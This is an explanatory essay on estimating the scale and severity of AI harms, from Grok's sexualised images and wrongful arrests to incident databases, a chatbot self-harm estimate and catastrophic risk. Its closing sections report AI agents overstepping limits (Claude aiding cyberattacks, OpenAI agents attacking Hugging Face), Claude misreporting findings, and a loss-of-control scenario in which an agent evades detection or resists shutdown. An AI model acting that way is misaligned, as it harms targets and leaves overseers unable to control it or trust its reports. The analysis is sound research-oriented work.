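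Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok, the network's built-in chatbot, publicly undress her. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Elon Musk, who runs the company behind Grok, said he knew of no naked images of minors. In mid-January, after regulators in several countries had begun to investigate, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

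Critics of the company estimated the total, and not every sexualised image was a nude or showed someone who objected. But even if only one in 100 showed a real person against her will, that would be 30,000 images in less than two weeks. Grok made the images, so there is little doubt about causation. This is the clearest example so far of a fault in one widely used product harming many people at once. It also shows that a company can reduce such harm quickly once it decides to.

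Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could plausibly have harmed them. They classed the main harm to the child as sexualisation in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in 131, together about a third of the total. Compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. They warn that these figures count only what people report. A fake nude that spreads round a school is easy to notice, but a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never appear in the data. They also avoid claims about what caused the harm, and their coders agreed only moderately on which failures led to it.

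The study found that the main failure was usually in how people deployed, governed or used a system. Technical faults in the model were the main failure in only 196 incidents. Improving the model would therefore do little to prevent many of these incidents, such as those caused by apps designed to make nude images.

### Wrongful arrests

Police upload a picture of a suspect, and facial recognition software returns similar faces from a database. A match is supposed to be a lead, but officers sometimes treat it as an identification.

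In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Facial-recognition software had matched blurry security footage to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs, and investigators did little else before the arrest. The police admitted the mistake. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a facial-recognition match alone.

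Hoffmann counted at least 11 incidents of this kind. AI's role in them is unusually well established, because a record of the search often survives and the victim can sometimes prove he was elsewhere. The harm to each person arrested is serious, but the count is tiny. The true number is surely higher, since defendants do not always learn that police used the software. No one publishes how many searches police run, so the rate of harm cannot be compared with that of human eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes.

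COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, may have affected far more people. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hoffmann thinks the scores probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. COMPAS's maker replied to ProPublica that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either group.

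A program's high-risk labels can be equally accurate for two groups even if it wrongly labels a larger share of the people who never reoffend in one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. The program labels 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high-risk, and 60 per cent of the labels are correct in each. It has then wrongly labelled 200 of the 500 people in the first group who never reoffend, or 40 per cent, and 80 of the 700 in the second, or 11 per cent. When reoffending rates differ, no imperfect score can be equally fair by both standards. The disparity is well documented, but judges made the final decisions, and whether the disparity is a fault depends on which kind of fairness matters more.

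### Automated vehicles

Most deaths involving automated driving have happened in cars that still needed a driver. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when it fails, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The US road-safety regulator reviewed 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and in 2024 identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. According to Hoffmann, investigators also found many crashes in which the system returned control to the driver less than a second before impact.

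In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third to blame for a 2019 crash that killed a 22-year-old woman, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

Cars with no driver have a much better record. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. In a separate analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

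Waymo took part in both studies, but crash reports are compulsory and insurance claims come from other people, so it would be difficult to hide a bad record. The evidence is weaker on deaths, because American drivers kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Waymo also drives only in places it has chosen. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

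A list of AI incidents would include every Waymo crash but not the injuries that human drivers would have caused on the same journeys. If the published rates hold, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce total harm even as AI incidents increased. No other category here can be compared so well with people doing the same job.

### Jobs and wages

Some harms never appear as incidents, including the slow damage to work, markets and politics that Acemoglu warned of. There is now some evidence on all three.

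He argues that companies may automate work even when it makes society poorer. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could produce only $20 worth an hour in her next best job, and a machine can do her work for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but society loses $5 because it spends $25 on the machine to free labour worth $20. Close monitoring of staff can also shift income from workers to employers without increasing output. Starbucks is a mild example. According to Hoffmann, its scheduling software matched shifts to expected customers, which saved the company money but left staff with erratic hours and pay.

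Acemoglu did not expect mass unemployment soon, and it has not happened. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cited figures from the journalist Derek Thompson showing that American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to the workers' pay or hours.

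The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to track employment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates may explain some of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding technology companies, which makes AI a more likely explanation but does not prove it.

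A fall in employment concentrated among new entrants could be serious and still barely affect national unemployment. But the general damage to jobs many people feared has not appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any such damage to come slowly, because companies have to reorganise their work before AI can replace much of it.

### Competition and privacy

Acemoglu also warned that companies with a lot of personal data could work out the most each customer would pay. Competition might weaken too, because if a shop knows its regular customers well enough to keep them with special offers, a rival gains little by cutting prices to attract them and may raise its prices instead. Individuals cannot prevent the loss of privacy, since data about one person reveals a lot about similar people.

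Companies have experimented with prices. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners had several hundred volunteers check the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same moment. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with differences of up to 23 per cent. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, and it stopped the tests within weeks. The investigation did not show that Instacart used personal data to charge anyone more, which is the practice Acemoglu had in mind.

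The evidence of harm from rent-setting software is stronger. The US Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave the software company RealPage their confidential data and used its recommendations to keep rents high. White House economists estimated that this cost American tenants at least $3.8 billion in 2023, more than four times the AI-related fraud that the FBI recorded two years later. RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled in November 2025, agreeing to limits on the data it uses, so the $3.8 billion is an official estimate and not a court's finding. In 2024 a regulator fined the South Korean online shop Coupang more than $100 million for manipulating search rankings in favour of its own products, a finding Coupang disputes.

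Most of the privacy cases involve companies keeping data they should have deleted. Jiao and colleagues cite Amazon, which the Federal Trade Commission accused in 2023 of keeping children's voice recordings after parents asked it to delete them. Amazon paid $25 million to settle.

Competition and consumer law applied to all these practices. In the market for AI itself, the monopoly prices that critics feared have not appeared. The price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell more than 200-fold in two years.

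### Political debate

Acemoglu thought AI had already changed politics through the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Platform owners want to keep people hooked, which favours divisive posts, and users may end up hearing only from people like themselves.

Large experiments during the 2020 American election seemed to contradict him. Researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order, and after three months the users were no less polarised. Germain Gauthier and colleagues offered a possible explanation in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right on several current issues, but switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led users to follow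 new political accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only removes the algorithm may therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

Even so, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find one in 2025, when they changed how much hostile political content about 1,250 X users saw. Seeing less of it for ten days made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the choice of posts can affect hostility. It does not show how much of America's polarisation is due to algorithms, and polarisation began rising decades before social media existed.

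Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the 2024 elections they studied in Britain, the European Union and the United States, although many people had expected deepfakes to swing that year's elections.

Persuasion by chatbots may prove a bigger problem. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots, and reported in 2025 that a short conversation could shift people's views by several points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants were paid to take part, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to start the conversation.

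## How the scale of harm is estimated

Nobody can add these cases into a total, because they come from different countries and years and involve different kinds of loss. People usually quote a count of incidents instead. The AI Incident Database, the non-profit collection of press reports that Hoffmann used, listed 149 incidents for 2023. Stanford HAI gives the database's totals as 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's monitor, which collects AI news automatically, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

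Both counts have risen steeply, but they are counts of news stories about harm, and the two organisations collect and sort the stories differently.

### What the databases collect

Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received by spring 2026, usually after coming across a news article. An editor then decides whether each submission describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Because the harm only has to be alleged, the untested allegations in the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides count as incidents.

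Editors also group reports of the same event by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One news report mentions 54 workers who needed treatment and another mentions 24 who went to hospital, and both reports belong to a single incident. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). One incident can involve dozens of injured people or one fake advertisement, so the yearly total does not measure the scale of harm.

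The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. An incident must have led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly do so. As written, this definition of an incident is stricter than the AI Incident Database's, because it excludes near misses.

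In practice the monitor is looser. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classed as incidents a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs, a survey about workers whom employers had asked back after AI failed to replace them, and the case of a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude had deleted. The professor got the notes back, and the job cuts could do much more harm. But Qantas was outsourcing the work to a company in India, and the entry doesn't show how many of the jobs would have been cut without AI.

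The difference in method greatly affects the counts. The OECD monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards by 5 December, about 725 more than on 10 November, or 29 a day. The AI Incident Database adds about one a day.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents is the product of AI use, the harm rate and the share of harms that reach the database. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which is compatible with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous. Assuming the share reported stayed the same, the harm rate fell by 22 per cent if use doubled, but rose by 29 per cent if use grew by a fifth. If use doubled and journalists also became twice as likely to cover a given harm, the harm rate fell by 61 per cent.

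Both AI use and the reporting of incidents have grown. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny.

The count also depends on how the editors search for incidents. The database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that many of them were not recent. Atherton had been searching news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed, and he found a string of fake advertisements from 2023 and 2024, including one that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. A few months of searching in Indonesian might have turned up just as many. Such additions keep changing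 the totals for past years. The OECD changed its whole method of classification in November 2024 and then had to reclassify its older entries, so a graph that crosses that date may partly show the change of method.

Some other measures have not risen in the same way. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. In Stanford HAI's survey with McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, although among those organisations the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Neither measure is conclusive. Incidents could fall as a proportion of AI news merely because journalists are writing more about AI companies' share prices, and a manager who answers a survey may not know how the company's software has affected its customers.

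A single total can also hide opposite trends, so trends have to be assessed separately for each type of harm. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022.

### Missing harms and duplicate ones

Most harm from AI never reaches a database, because somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If half of all cases got through each of these six stages (an invented figure), only one harm in 64 would reach the database. If the share rose to 60 per cent at each stage, the count would roughly triple with no increase in actual harm.

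These stages favour sudden, shocking events in English-speaking countries. A robotaxi that kills a pedestrian in San Francisco will almost certainly be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern. Victims who know what happened often don't report it either. Surveys carried out between 2005 and 2017 suggest that only about 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If the same is true of online investment scams, the real number of victims is about 20 times the number of complaints.

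The databases can also overcount. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about a general problem rather than a particular event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Many duplicates arise because the monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days. If a family sues a year after a death, the software is likely to record news of the lawsuit as a new incident.

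Composite stories also distort the AI Incident Database. The same search there found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but six of the 12 were safety tests or composite stories. A language model estimated that the entries represented two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite stories, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

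A carefully checked database can still provide a minimum, since the total harm includes at least the genuine cases on record. Researchers need other evidence to estimate the total.

### Separating harm from exposure

Epidemiologists have long studied diseases that many patients never report, in populations of unknown size. Mengesha and colleagues borrow from their methods. An analyst begins with a precise four-part question, illustrated here by the one they asked about chatbots and suicide.

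- *Subject*: who or what is at risk. Example: conversations between American users and chatbots.
- *Opportunity*: what exposes them to the harm. Example: the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- *Risk event*: the harm to count. Example: the chatbot encourages the suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- *Timeframe*: the period. Example: the calendar year 2024, compared with 2025.

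Without precision, an analyst might add together a teenager's death, a laboratory test and a warning from a psychologists' association, all of which appeared in a search of the AI Incident Database.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each. An official record, such as a register of car crashes, is best. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statements. If those are missing too, experts give a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues treat that as a finding in itself, because it identifies a harm nobody is measuring properly.

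Finally, the analyst compares the two periods and places the harm in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to show which way the harm rate or exposure is moving, the harm is unclassifiable. The names can be misleading, since a harm counts as "mitigating" whenever its rate falls while exposure rises, even if total harm is growing quickly.

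### The chatbot estimate

No company publishes the number of conversations that fit the question, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it in four steps.

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They took the American share, about 18 per cent, and scaled it up to cover other chatbots by using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which had fallen from about 75 to 60 per cent. This gave 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
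3. They multiplied each week's users by 0.15 per cent. This is the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
4. They multiplied the result by the share of conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply. From OpenAI's tests, they put this at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October, as OpenAI replaced its default model with safer ones.

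| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a harmful or inadequate reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The harm rate nearly halved while total harm grew by two-thirds, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues print the change in the harm rate as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8 and would mean that chatbots had become more dangerous. But the value they give is 0.55, which fits 1.7/3, the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure.

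They also calculated how confident they could be, assuming that each figure for harm had a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and each figure for exposure within a factor of 1.5. A computer then drew random combinations of values from those ranges. The harm rate fell in about 82 per cent of the draws and rose in about 14 per cent. They treated only the difference, about 69 per cent, as classifiable. The final probabilities are 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 9.8 per cent for escalating and 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable.

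The factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. With a factor of four for harm, "unclassifiable" would become the most likely answer, at about 57 per cent.

### What the chatbot estimate rests on

The 0.15 per cent is a share of users, not of conversations. A person who has five such conversations in a week counts once, and a person who has one conversation that runs over three weeks counts three times. OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, but the estimate applies it to every week since January 2024. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its software flags some by mistake. Because the conversations are so rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 users in every 100,000 are discussing suicide, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 190 people,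 more than half of them wrongly.

Applying the figure to other companies adds uncertainty. By May 2026, Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Character.AI's users are often teenagers, and its chatbots tend to agree with them, so both the share of users in distress and the share of bad replies could be much higher there. These gaps matter more each year as ChatGPT's market share shrinks. The count of 243 million weekly users is also hard to believe, since it equals about seven in ten Americans of all ages, unless it counts many people once for each chatbot they use.

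Errors of this kind affect the totals much more than the harm rate. If the true share of users were 0.3 per cent in both years, there would be twice as many relevant conversations and bad replies, but the harm rate would be the same. An error that stays constant from year to year cancels out of the trend, which is a good reason to trust the direction of such an estimate more than its size.

The harm rate depends instead on the shares of bad replies, and the evidence for those is weaker. OpenAI deliberately fills its tests with conversations that are likely to make a model fail, and it states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also marks a reply as bad if it falls short of its guidelines in any way, even if the fault is much milder than encouraging suicide. The true number of harmful replies in 2025 could therefore be far below 4 million, and nobody knows how many of these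 conversations led anyone to self-harm.

The improvement is probably real. OpenAI estimates that its October update cut bad replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent in real conversations. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the new model than from its predecessor, GPT-4o. That reduction is large but smaller than the fall from 60 to 8 per cent in the estimate. All the figures come from OpenAI.

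Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. On the same assumptions, American users received about 31,000 bad replies a week in January 2024. If use grew steadily, they were receiving around 150,000 a week by July 2025, but only about 29,000 a week in December, after the updates. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. At the start of 2026, a writer could have correctly used the same estimate to say that total harm had grown by two-thirds in a year or that it had fallen by four-fifths since the summer.

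### Harms that are easier and harder to measure

Harm from driverless cars is easier to estimate because the United States requires crashes to be reported. The reports record 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property but injured no one. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the method gives a 91 per cent chance that the trajectory is mitigating.

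The mileage for 2025 is the weak point because it depends on Waymo's share of the industry. Two sources put that share at 49 and 68 per cent, and Mengesha and colleagues used a figure in between. Using one source or the other would make the 2025 rate about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. The conclusion still holds because both rates are below 9.4.

They could not classify three other harms.

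- *AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.* In one set of industry data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many attacks failed.
- *Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match.* Campaigners document about two cases a year. Seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches in roughly five years, and the larger number run by state and local police is unknown.
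- *Investment scams that use deepfakes.* Losses and attempts are probably both growing, but the evidence does not show which is growing faster.

Cyberattacks and scams are hard to measure because criminals don't publish their failures, so exposure is unknown. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the AI Incident Database in January 2025, so the method works poorly for some of the harms that people report most.

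### The same mistake everywhere

Harm from AI could also be unusually wide, because many organisations use the same few models and so make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a million qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, almost nobody is turned down by all ten. If all ten use the same software, the same 100,000 people are turned down everywhere. Both cases involve a million wrongful rejections, but an applicant who loses one job out of ten suffers much less than one who cannot find work at all.

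*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports experiments on standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness. When decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, bad outcomes reliably fell more often on the same people, a pattern researchers call outcome homogenisation. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that only compared men with women, or black applicants with white ones, could miss much of it.

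Using models from different companies may not reduce the scale of harm much. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

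Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when everyone adopts the same algorithm, the overall quality of decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each user alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms are each looking for one outstanding candidate in a large pool. Each firm's interviewers have an independent 60 per cent chance of spotting her, so the chance that at least one firm does is 84 per cent. An algorithm spots her 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ranks her near the bottom. Either firm would improve its own chance by switching to the algorithm. But if both switch, they miss her in the same cases, and the chance that at least one firm spots her falls to 70 per cent.

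This proves that such losses are possible but does not show how common they are. If the algorithm in the example were right 90 per cent of the time, both firms and the candidate would gain from it, though the people it missed would still have no other firm to apply to.

When many people use the same model, improvements also reach them quickly. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in 2025, it changed the replies that hundreds of millions of people received, whereas retraining thousands of separate helplines would have taken years. But a faulty update would spread just as fast, and no one could predict it from the previous year's estimate.

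### Harm compared with what

All these estimates include what went wrong with AI but leave out what would have gone wrong without it. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis has to consider net harm by subtracting the harm that AI prevents when it replaces something else, but they do not attempt to do this.

The scale of harm from driverless cars is fairly easy to estimate, since the Waymo studies already compare them with human drivers. The estimate would change if many passengers would otherwise have taken a train, which is safer than a car.

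For chatbots, the subtraction depends on whether people in distress would otherwise have called a friend or a helpline, or talked to nobody. Suppose, with invented figures, that in every million such conversations, chatbots cause 30 people to harm themselves and stop 50 who otherwise would have. That is 20 fewer cases than if those people had no help at all. But if they would otherwise have called a helpline that stopped 80, the chatbots leave 60 more people hurt. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities. The answer matters for many people, since Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from October 2025 in which 35 per cent of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support.

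Suppose unregulated chatbots prevent 50 cases of self-harm per million conversations and cause 30, a net reduction of 20. The 30 people harmed are different from the 50 helped, so the net benefit does not help them. It also does not show that rules are unnecessary, because rules would change chatbots without abolishing them. If chatbots that had to pass a safety test would achieve a net reduction of 40, then the lack of a rule results in 20 more cases per million conversations, even though unregulated chatbots do more good than harm.

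## How severe the worst harms could be

The disasters people fear most from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their likelihood by counting past cases, as they could for frequent harms. An estimate means little unless its author says exactly what kind of event it covers.

### Rating severity

Researchers usually sort harms into ordered levels. The research group MIT FutureTech published the scale used in a large survey of AI experts in 2025. The scale covers ten kinds of harm.

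| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The levels are very unevenly spaced, since "severe" covers from 100 deaths to a million. A loss of $50 billion fits no level. Saeri, Graham and colleagues explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

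The deaths and dollar amounts in the two columns aren't equivalent either. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, not a million.

Ratings like these are ordinal: they put harms in order but don't measure the distance between them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) makes this point about MIT's incident data, which rates 1,498 incidents from 0 to 5 on the same ten kinds of harm. Averaging such ratings can be misleading. If four incidents get a 1 for physical harm and a fifth gets a 5, their average is 1.8. Five incidents that all get a 2 have a higher average, but on the scale above they killed nobody, while the first five killed more than a million people.

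Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each severity level instead of averaging them. For direct financial loss, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only ten at level 5. Their main index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the levels. Environmental harm scores highest on this index, apparently because almost every incident caused so little of it. It scores lowest on their simpler measure, which shows how far the direct ratings lean towards the severe end. They warn that a high score on the main index does not mean greater severity, so the index is an odd guide to which harms deserve attention first.

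### Thresholds in law

California and New York each set a single threshold instead of a scale. The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

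New York's RAISE Act originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, adopts California's figures. Under the New York State Senate's text, a fall in share value does not count as damage.

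These thresholds are lower than the survey's by a factor of 20,000 for deaths and 100 for money. But the words "single incident" exclude most of the harm that AI has done so far. If 60 teenagers killed themselves over a year after talking to the same chatbot, a court would probably treat the deaths as 60 separate incidents, none of which would come close to the threshold.

### Expected loss and its limit

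Economists often multiply a harm's severity by its likelihood to get the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long time. A harm that kills 1,000 people every year and one that has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing a million both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, but they call for very different policies.

Officials can learn from the steady harm by trying a rule, seeing whether deaths fall to 800, and changing the rule if they don't. Courts and insurers can compensate each year's victims. The rare disaster has a 95 per cent chance of not happening in the next 50 years, so a useless rule would probably seem to be working. Governments therefore have to rely on understanding the causes, and to prepare hospitals and emergency supplies in advance, since no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

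Expected loss also leaves out whether people can undo the harm. Australia could repay the victims of Robodebt, but it could not undo the suicides of two young men. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the greater difference is between the two wars, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. Some philosophers reject this because they think that people who never exist lose nothing. For them, extinction would be terrible mainly because eight billion people would die. On Parfit's view, a very small chance of extinction could matter more than all the harms in the incident databases combined.

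### Large cyberattacks

To cause a catastrophe, cyberattackers would need to find a weakness in software that many organisations share, break into many of those organisations before anyone fixes it, disrupt something vital such as electricity or payments, and keep it out of action for longer than people can cope.

AI has reduced the human work needed for the early steps of a cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude's reports sometimes included things it had not found. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later needed no human hackers.

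The main obstacle to a catastrophic cyberattack is turning a break-in into lasting physical harm. Power grids and water systems use varied, specialised equipment, and their operators can often restore service by hand. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within six hours. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, did some $10 billion of damage around the world. That is ten times the American states' threshold but a tenth of the survey's. Deaths from cyberattacks are harder to find, but after a 2024 attack on a company that analysed blood for London hospitals, one hospital trust confirmed that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

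An attack that cost $100 billion is fairly easy to imagine, since it would cost about ten times as much as one that has already happened. An attack that killed a million people would have to disable essential services across a large area for weeks, despite everyone's efforts to restore them.

### Biological attack

An infectious disease keeps spreading after an attacker releases it, so even someone with few resources can cause great damage. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts. For AI to cause a deliberate epidemic, someone would have to want one, use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release a pathogen that spreads widely before health authorities contain it.

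AI models are already strong on biological knowledge. In a 2025 test of practical problems in virology, OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their newest models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

The main obstacle to making a biological weapon is the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it used nerve gas instead when it attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested how far AI removes this obstacle by giving 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group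 completed the core tasks, compared with 7 per cent of the internet-only group.

That result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Models have also improved a good deal since then, and a trained biologist might gain more from them than a novice.

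### Loss of control over AI agents

In the third scenario, no human intends the harm. An agent pursues a goal, or uses a method, that its operators do not want. It gains enough access and computing power to act, avoids detection or resists being shut down, and does damage that people cannot stop or reverse.

The best evidence on the first steps is the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California is suing OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a huge archive of the agents' messages.

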